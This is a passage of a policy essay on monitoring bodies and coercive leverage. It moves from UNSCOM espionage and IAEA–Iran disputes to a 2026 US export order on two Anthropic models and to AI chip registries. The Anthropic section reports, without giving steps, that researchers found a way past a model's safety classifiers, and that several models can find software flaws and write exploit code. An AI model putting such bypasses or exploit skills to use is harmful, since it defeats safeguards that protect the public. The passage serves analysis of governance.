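In March 1998 the United States took over the operation, doing alone what three governments had done before. Automatic receivers replaced the scanners and sent the signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA). Ritter claimed that Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to control the intelligence. American officials said the inspectors would have been in danger if Iraq had found the scanners on them, and Time reported that the volume of recordings had also become a problem. Only Ekeus's successor, the Australian Richard Butler, and Butler's American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see the results. The NSA supplied partial transcripts, whereas Israel had supplied complete ones.

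American officials confirmed the operation in January 1999. They admitted that Washington had kept material unrelated to weapons, including some that might help it destabilise Saddam Hussein's government, but said it had been of little value. They argued the overlap was unavoidable because the forces hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam and used the same radio frequencies. Ekeus said he had warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997.

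The interception is fairly easy to defend, since UNSCOM's chairman had approved it and it served the search for weapons. The arrangement is harder to defend because UNSCOM could not tell whether it was receiving everything relevant. At one point its officials were so suspicious that the Americans let them visit the NSA to look at the raw material. UNSCOM had no power to block the NSA's searches, whereas SWIFT, by the Treasury's account, eventually had representatives who could block a search of its records.

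### What remains an allegation

Two more serious charges went beyond what officials had confirmed. One was that the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* traces this charge to newspaper reports based on sources in the office of the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan. Annan's spokesman replied that the office had "only rumours" about UNSCOM and American intelligence (United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999)), but he spoke before Washington had confirmed the main facts of the radio operation, so his reply does little to settle the matter.

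The other charge concerned UNSCOM's cameras. In March 1996 UNSCOM began sending camera pictures from distant sites to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives. They had installed hidden antennas in the relays to pick up the Iraqi army's microwave messages, which travel in narrow beams from hilltop to hilltop and are hard to intercept from the air. UNSCOM did not know about this and gained nothing from it. One inspector said the commission had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

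Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, writes that the antennas differed from the operation Washington had admitted in that UNSCOM did not know about them and they gathered information unrelated to its mandate.

Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were constantly taking the relays apart and should have noticed anything odd. But in January a senior American official had denied placing agents on UN teams, and in March the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat a categorical denial. This change, along with the technical detail, makes the story probably true in outline, though unproven.

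Gellman's sources also said that officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but went ahead because they thought the information was valuable and discovery unlikely. If they are right, the United States knowingly risked a shared safety system for an advantage over one country.

### What the spying cost

The spying reports made it harder for the inspectors to return to Iraq, but they did not end the inspections. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left in December, just before the air strikes. After the reports, Iraq claimed vindication, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*, Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term.

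In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, by 11 votes to none with four abstentions (United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999)). About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by the following April. Inspectors returned to Iraq only in November 2002, after nearly four years in which nobody could check its weapons sites. Ekeus later told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that the Council had dissolved arguably the most successful inspection regime in the history of disarmament (Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*).

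It is hard to say how much of this the spying caused. The Council was already divided over whether to lift sanctions, and Iraq had stopped cooperating for its own reasons. But Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, and its opponents could no longer dismiss the accusation as propaganda.

A UN panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim had recommended changes in March 1999, and UNMOVIC adopted most of them:

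- Its staff were UN employees, and the UN Charter forbade them to take instructions from any government.
- Governments could give it intelligence but were not supposed to receive any in return. Apart from the chairman, a single office received all of it.
- Its own technical division installed and maintained the monitoring equipment.

The last rule matters most if the antenna story is true. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that international inspectors could count chips in data centres and install security cameras, which someone would also have to build.

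### The IAEA's protections

The IAEA is a permanent body with members all over the world, and its rules address many of the problems that damaged UNSCOM. Its inspectors audit records, measure uranium and review footage from sealed cameras to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

Inspectors work for the agency and may not take orders from any government, including their own. The agency must protect the secrets it learns, and only officials who need detailed inspection data for their work are supposed to see it. A country can refuse a particular inspector. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors decides by a majority of those voting whether a country has broken its obligations, and no member has a veto.

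These rules have gaps. The agency sends its reports on Iran to member governments in confidence, but journalists usually get them within hours. The agency also takes intelligence from governments, as UNSCOM did, and some of its questions to Iran followed leads from Israel. Countries can refuse inspectors, which guards against spies, but Iran used this right in 2023 to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

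A majority vote protects a country from one hostile government but not from a group of them. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

### Iran stops cooperating

On 25 June, a day after the ceasefire, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA (L'Orient Today, *Iran officially suspends cooperation with IAEA*, 2025). Of the 223 members present, 221 voted in favour (JURIST, *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*). The law, which took effect on 2 July, requires Iran's Supreme National Security Council to approve any future inspection (Reuters, *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister*, 2025).

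Shafaq News' *Iran formally suspends IAEA cooperation* quotes the foreign ministry's complaint that the agency "ignores or even justifies strikes on our sites." Iran's judiciary also announced plans for legal action against the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi. The agency at first replied only that it was waiting for official information. Its inspectors were still in Iran that day, according to Iran International's *IAEA inspectors still in Iran after Tehran suspends cooperation* (2025), but they left soon afterwards.

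In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, which Grossi said were fully in line with Iran's existing obligations. European governments objected that the agreement set no dates for visiting the bombed sites (Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The agreement collapsed after UN sanctions on Iran returned.

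The dispute was no closer to a settlement in late 2026. The Board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, and in October Grossi told the Council that giving inspectors access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). In November the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and suggested a gradual return to inspections (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other site, and the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent needed for a bomb, and nobody outside Iran could verify where it was.

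On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet.

Some of Iran's accusations are stronger than others. According to the Stimson Center, critics say the agency has sided with Western governments under Grossi, and they cite a February 2025 report on unexplained uranium traces. Iran's opponents see those traces as a legitimate reason to ask about past weapons research, and they are right that the agency would be failing at its job if it did not ask. Iranian officials have also long claimed that the agency's secrets reach Israel, but they have offered no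 evidence as convincing as Washington's admissions about UNSCOM.

But Iran has a reasonable argument for refusing inspections even if no inspector has spied. A precise account of where its remaining uranium is stored would be very useful to a government planning another strike, and one of the governments demanding inspections had bombed the sites. Punishing a leak under confidentiality rules would not undo it. Iran is still legally bound to allow inspections, though, and its refusal leaves other countries to assume the worst, which could itself lead to another attack.

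### A network whose data everyone receives

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world, most of which are already running. Some stations measure shaking in the ground, and others pick up sound in the oceans, low-frequency waves in the air or radioactive particles and gases. They send their measurements to a data centre in Vienna, where every country that has signed the treaty can obtain the raw data and the centre's analysis.

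When North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. A small country with no spy satellites could look at the same data as the United States and hire its own seismologist to interpret it. In UNSCOM's radio operation, by contrast, the inspectors saw only what the NSA chose to give them.

Other features limit what one government can gain. Each station belongs to the country responsible for it, usually the host, so no foreign engineers need to build relays there. Digital signatures on the data make tampering easier to detect. The instruments collect little secret information; a seismometer, for example, cannot intercept military radio traffic. The Vienna centre leaves governments to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion, so they have less reason to pressure its staff.

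The United States still knows more than most other signatories because it also runs its own detection network. Equal access narrows this lead by giving the others more information.

The test-ban body has no chokepoint to exploit. The Turkish bank has to go through New York to pay the Indian one, but Turkey and India can deal with each other without Vienna. A country that lost the data would know less about earthquakes and nuclear tests but could otherwise carry on as before. The body cannot punish a violator either. Its inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force, which requires all 44 named countries to ratify it. Several, including the United States, have not.

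### Four design choices and their costs

| Body | Who sees the raw data | Who employs the staff | Who can stop the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | For radio intercepts from 1998, the United States | Mostly the governments that lent them | Iraq, or the Security Council | Governments, for most of the staff |
| UNMOVIC | The commission | The United Nations | Iraq, or the Security Council | The UN, from Iraq's oil revenue |
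| IAEA | Agency officials who need it | The agency | The inspected country | Member states, by fixed shares |
| Test-ban network | Every signatory | Station operators, and the organisation in Vienna | A host, for its own stations | Signatories, by fixed shares |

Sharing all raw data with every state is the best protection against one state gaining a private advantage, but it works only for data that is safe to share. The IAEA could not send detailed footage of a uranium enrichment plant to every government without teaching some of them how to build one. It has to keep its data secret, so countries must trust its staff.

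UNMOVIC's rule that intelligence should flow only one way, from governments to inspectors, had a different drawback. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued that inspectors who found suspicious equipment needed to ask the supplier country about it, and that this country could then prosecute illegal exporters. The institute's distinction between this kind of exchange and spying is sound in principle, but an inspected country cannot tell which is taking place. The rule also left UNMOVIC dependent on the governments that gave it tips, because they could influence where it looked. Hans Blix, its chairman, said in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that a tip from an intelligence agency led to one find of hidden documents.

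**Employment.** Inspectors are less likely to report to their home governments if the UN pays them and controls their careers. But much of the weapons expertise is in national laboratories and armed forces, and replacing lent staff took time, which UNMOVIC had little of. In March 2000 the American senator Sam Brownback complained that Washington had agreed to "water down" inspections (Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Saddam's Iraq* (2000)). This was unfair as a description of UNMOVIC's legal powers, because it had kept UNSCOM's right to go anywhere, but it had lost much of UNSCOM's experience.

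Fixed funding shares make it harder for a rich member to buy influence by offering to pay for a favourite project, but they do not stop it from withholding what it owes. In 1982 the United States suspended its participation in the IAEA and held back money after the agency's members rejected Israel's credentials. Iraq's oil revenue was a more secure source of funding for UNMOVIC because the UN controlled the account, but it could do so only because Iraq was under sanctions.

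In weapons inspection, a country can cut off the hub that monitors it, whereas in finance the government with authority over the hub can cut off a user. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations in the test-ban network stopped sending data for days, and Russian diplomats said that sending it was voluntary. The power to withhold data protects countries that fear espionage, but it protects countries that are hiding weapons equally well. The Security Council could override a refusal by threatening force, as it did with Iraq, but any of its five permanent members can veto that to protect itself or an ally.

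## The 2026 US order cutting foreign access to two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred the American company Anthropic from giving any foreigner access without a licence to two AI models it had released three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model (one of the most capable AI models available).

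Iran could stop inspections by keeping the inspectors out, but foreign users of the two models had no similar way to resist the order. In that respect, the order resembles the financial cases. It is harder to say whether it was also coercion, because the US government did not ask any foreign government to do anything.

### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. This skill would help a thief as much as it helps a bank repair its own systems. Anthropic therefore released the model to the public as Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that seem to involve help with an attack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to organisations it trusted to use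 it for defence, through its Project Glasswing programme.

Glasswing had already strained Anthropic's relations with Washington. It began in April with an earlier Mythos model and 12 American companies, then took in about 40 more. Foreign governments and businesses also wanted access to check their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that officials approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more.

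One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off a global telecommunications firm soon after the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

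### The phone call and the letter

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a way past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger cyberattacks pose to banks. Jassy told him about the Fable 5 finding but said he was also worried about the hacking capabilities of every leading company's models.

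It was unclear whether Amazon's researchers had been testing the model at the White House's request, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Five other companies reportedly gave warnings too, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing them to any "foreign person," wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no reason, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

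In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it believed officials were acting on a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, for which they had given it only verbal evidence. It objected that the flaws the researchers found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also argued that no company can make a model impossible to trick, so the same standard would stop every new release in the industry. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

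Two weeks later Anthropic published tests in which several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If these results are right, the order denied foreign spies a capability that a Chinese model already offered. Anthropic had a stake in the results, but *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a security researcher who saw the work and also thought it was ordinary defensive research.

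Anthropic's tests don't settle the matter, because officials may have feared what else the method would unlock. If one trick gets past the safeguards, another might give access to skills that the weaker models lack. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a general way past the safeguards, even though the company, the American and British governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours testing before the release.

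The Amazon report also cannot explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5. That model never had Fable 5's full safeguards, so a way to bypass them did not make it more dangerous. Fear of leaks to China is a better explanation. Lutnick cited a rule about foreign military intelligence, and two weeks later he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks," meaning the risk that a product reaches someone other than its approved user. Press reports also mentioned unauthorised Chinese access to Mythos. Hoefer cautions that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised it.

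### Using a model as an export

The order relied on the deemed export rule in American export law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Suppose bank A, the New York bank in the yarn payment, had been using Fable 5 to check its payment software. Under Lutnick's letter, an American engineer there could have kept using the model, but an Indian colleague on a temporary visa could not have. Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access.

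Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control office, privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* gives two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS rule lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

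Neither ground fits the order well. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and its website still carried that advice. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given the bureau power over remote access, which implies that the bureau lacked it. BIS had earlier written a rule for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but it had never controlled a model as such. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, yet Lutnick applied the licence requirement to every foreigner. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground."

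Loveless gives the best defence of the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a model with these skills has both civilian and military uses, which is what the controls exist for. If officials think foreigners can unlock dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* explains that this logic treats access to an AI model's abilities like the transfer of controlled technical knowledge.

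That is a reasonable account of what the law might be for, but it does not address the bureau's own published advice on remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order soon afterwards, which gave the court less reason to decide the question. The Banco Delta Asia case had also ended without a ruling on the government's finding, when the parties settled.

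Lutnick faced fewer procedural hurdles than the Treasury did in Macau because BIS could impose the restriction without a formal regulation. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the restriction and that the law did not require them to.

### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington within two days, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. Access then returned in two steps.

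| Date | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | The general public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Order | By law, no foreigner without a licence; in practice, nobody | The same |
| 26 June | Second letter | Still nobody | More than 100 American institutions |
| 30 June | Order lifted | Everybody, from the next day | No licence needed, but Anthropic still coordinated wider access with the government |

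In the second letter, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described the partners as major companies and government agencies. European organisations still could not use the stronger model, but an Indian engineer could if her employer was on the list, so Lutnick had evidently stopped treating nationality as a danger in itself.

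The third letter ended the licence requirement altogether, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Lutnick acted after Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks."

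Anthropic published its promises to the government at the same time. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will:

- let designated government partners test the model and its safeguards before a broad release
- tell officials quickly about serious ways past the safeguards and patterns of misuse
- set up teams and provide computing power for joint research with the government
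- help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Lutnick's second letter mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that he did not elaborate. The word "releases" suggests some official influence over when a model comes out. Lutnick later said on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyse and approve" Fable 5, according to *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*. The published promises give allied governments no say over their own citizens' access.

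The role of CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, is only partly clear. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He did not make clear whether CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before Lutnick sent the letter. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose supposed weakness had led to the order, and agree that both are extraordinarily strong.

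### Testing Farrell and Newman's two conditions

The order met the first condition, jurisdiction. Anthropic is an American company, its executives can be imprisoned in the United States, and it complied in less than five hours even though it said publicly that the government was wrong.

The second condition is a competent agency with a law behind it. Farrell and Newman thought in 2019 that Washington had no such agency for internet services. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used a letter and an old licensing rule to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its models. The order's legal basis was doubtful, but Anthropic complied because a court might have taken months to decide and the company was not willing to risk prosecution in the meantime.

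The Commerce Department had no way to cut off only foreigners. A New York bank has to know who its customers are, so it can freeze one account and leave others open. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so American customers lost the models too. That made the order more disruptive within the US and probably shortened it. Companies that build Fable 5 into their own software face the same problem and, according to National Law Review, are likely to need controls on which employees, and even which automated systems, can reach a restricted model. If AI companies begin to verify their users' identities, perhaps for good safety reasons, a later government could exclude foreigners without cutting off Americans.

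A weak form of the panopticon effect is also possible. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. SWIFT kept European banks' messages at an American centre for its own technical reasons, and the Treasury later subpoenaed them. Anthropic has promised officials only its findings about misuse, not the records themselves, but an American court could order it to hand over the records.

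### A safety measure or coercion

The order can be read as a safety measure. Anthropic had repeatedly warned that models of this class were too dangerous for the general public, so officials had good reason to act within a day when they heard that somebody had got past the safeguards. Export law was the quickest tool they had, and because it sorts people by nationality, the exclusion of allies may have been a by-product. Commerce's later actions fit this reading. It first exempted organisations it trusted, including their foreign staff, and ended the order once a new classifier was in place.

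The order fit the danger badly, which supports the view that it was coercive. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal who knew the method could legally have kept using Fable 5, while a French hospital could not. Weaker models stayed on sale, although Anthropic said they could do the same things. The government was also already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it tried to bar the Pentagon from using them to control autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Four months later, the order took the company's best products off the market while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to its models.

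The evidence that the order coerced Anthropic is much stronger than the evidence that it coerced foreigners. The government told Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and negotiated the terms with the company. It asked nothing of France or Japan, so neither country could have regained access sooner by changing its policies. By contrast, when the Treasury pressed SWIFT to drop Iranian banks, it wanted something from Iran.

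The earlier episode with the telecommunications company is closer to the financial pattern. Officials suspected a foreign firm and had an American company cut it off without a formal order, much as banks drop customers after hints from the Treasury. No hearing for the firm has been reported, and it could do little more than issue a denial in the press, as SK Telecom did.

The two readings are compatible, since the government could have been sincerely worried about safety and also welcomed the leverage. Kessler warned that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that stray from the path the president has laid down. That path is an executive order of 2 June, which sets up a framework for companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release and to work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The framework is voluntary,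 but Kessler was warning that companies that decline may have their models restricted.

### What foreign users lost, and how their governments responded

The loss was modest for most users. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available, and a company can change its AI model without consulting its trading partners. AI companies lack the network effects that keep banks in the dollar system, so they have a much weaker hold on their users than SWIFT has.

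Mythos 5 was harder to replace because, according to Anthropic, no other model matches it at finding flaws. Axios wrote that losing access had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. According to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, Al Carns, who had just resigned as Britain's armed forces minister, said British researchers had been studying the new model and hospitals had been trying it.

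The best substitutes were also American. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners at the government's request. A customer who had left Anthropic for OpenAI two weeks earlier would still have been waiting for the US government to allow access. As with payment systems, switching to a rival supplier protects a customer only if that supplier would refuse an American order.

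European governments complained but did not retaliate. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode another illustration of why Europe needs technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) also reported his objection. France's minister for European affairs, Benjamin Haddad, said Europe could not remain an open market for technology that others design, finance and control. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, promoted French electricity as a reason to build data centres in France, according to 24 Chasa's *Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, which relays a Politico report. Politico called the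 order the first time Washington had "switched off" Europeans' access to advanced American technology.

European researchers disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like these. He wants it to secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by trade threats. A contract alone would not have helped on 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey Lutnick's order whatever it had promised its customers. Trade threats might have helped, but the EU was unwilling to make such threats over Iran in 2018.

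Rieck's plan has its own difficulties. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral, the leading French company, had "fallen far behind," and that Europe lacks the necessary data centres and electricity. Another option is an open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves. No government can switch off a copy already on a hospital's own computers, but Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep releasing such models.

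### What outlasted the order

The approved list remained after the licence requirement ended. Officials had discussed Glasswing's members with Anthropic before June, but Lutnick's second letter limited all use of a model to a list of partners, and OpenAI took the same approach that day. OpenAI called its limited release a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases." *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the partners as vetted. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when Glasswing's foreign partners would get Mythos 5 back, even though they no longer needed a licence.

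Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, though he doubted that more regulation means more national security. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy in private letters to individual companies. Hoefer had warned in June that such decisions accumulate until they function as an unwritten rule.

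Anthropic is also drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners for rating the severity of methods that bypass a model's safeguards. The proposal scores each method on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. A government that accepted the scale would have to explain why a low score justified a worldwide ban, but the scale would not be binding, and American companies are writing it.

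The European Commission had presented its plans for technological sovereignty a week before the order, so the order may have added urgency to them but did not cause them. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister who is running for president, proposed a law to favour European technology.

In October, Anthropic warned investors that the government could impose similar restrictions again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which carried a Reuters report on Anthropic's share prospectus. Companies have to list even remote risks in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely another order is. But foreign customers also read prospectuses, and this one shows that Anthropic cannot promise to keep serving them.

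## Registries and location tracking for AI chips

Howard Lutnick could cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in one evening because customers reach the model over the internet and Anthropic could close the connection. Access to AI chips is harder to revoke once they are delivered. If a cloud company in Mumbai buys 1,000 advanced processors from Nvidia and the United States later has a dispute with India, the Commerce Department can stop the next shipment, but the chips already delivered will keep working for years.

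Several proposals would extend official control over advanced AI chips past the sale. The mildest is a compute registry, in which a government or shared body would record who holds the chips and where. Others would have chips report their own location, or stop working unless somebody renews a licence. Supporters want these measures for safety and to catch smugglers, but a buyer in Mumbai, for example, has to consider what else the people in charge could use them for.

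### What a registry would record

An entry would need at least the chip's type, serial number, owner and address. Nvidia would report the sale, the Mumbai company would confirm delivery, and anyone who resold the chips would report that too. Inspectors would have to visit and count the chips, or the registry would contain only what people chose to declare.

One purpose is to find smuggled chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. They had indicted three Chinese nationals the previous November over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports a senator's claim that at least eight Chinese networks had each handled more than $100 million.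 These are accusations, some from politicians who want tighter controls. If a registry listed 1,000 chips in Mumbai and an inspector found only 700, the inspector would know that 300 were missing and whom to ask.

The other purpose is to verify limits on training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 calculations. If each chip performs 10^15 calculations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, it performs 7.8 × 10^21 in 90 days, so a run of 10^25 in that time needs about 1,300 chips at full speed. Real runs are slower and need more. A registry would therefore be enough to show that the Mumbai company could not have done it in 90 days with 1,000 chips. A company with 100,000 chips could do it in little more than a day, so its registry entry would be of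 almost no use in determining whether it had.

Somebody has to find out what large owners' chips were doing. Cloud companies already keep billing records of chip-hours, power and network traffic. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reports that software trained on such signals has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and customers can also split a job among several cloud companies.

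The United States briefly had something close to a registry of large owners. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on clusters that could perform more than 10^20 calculations a second, the capacity of about 100,000 of the chips above. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari reasonably concludes that such reporting is practical to administer, but concedes that nobody tested whether it worked when companies had a reason to lie.

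### Leverage from control of supply

Washington has power over AI chips even without a registry. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC needs machines from a handful of companies, especially ASML in the Netherlands. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they can apply to chips that never enter the United States, just as American law can apply to a yarn payment between two foreigners.

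The United States can give Nvidia orders directly but has no such authority over ASML. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the Match Act, one of three chip bills before Congress in late 2026, would address this by having officials negotiate with allies for a period and then impose American controls abroad. Washington treated SWIFT similarly, working with Europe in 2012 and without it in 2018.

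Control of supply can also raise money. By January 2026 the Trump administration had said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and the president had announced that the United States would receive 25 percent, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. Clayton and colleagues' model, in which a dominant country charges foreigners for using its hub, applies almost literally here, more so than it does to banks, although Nvidia may bear part of the cost. By December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences.

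The Biden administration tried to ration chips for most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 put close allies in one tier, adversaries in another, and everyone else, including India and Turkey, in a middle tier with limits on how many chips they could buy. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the framework also covered AI models. Approved companies that wanted to run controlled models in middle-tier countries would have had to meet extensive security requirements from 2026. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*). Middle-tier countries avoided the limits, but the US government kept its power to license chips.

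### The Chip Security Act

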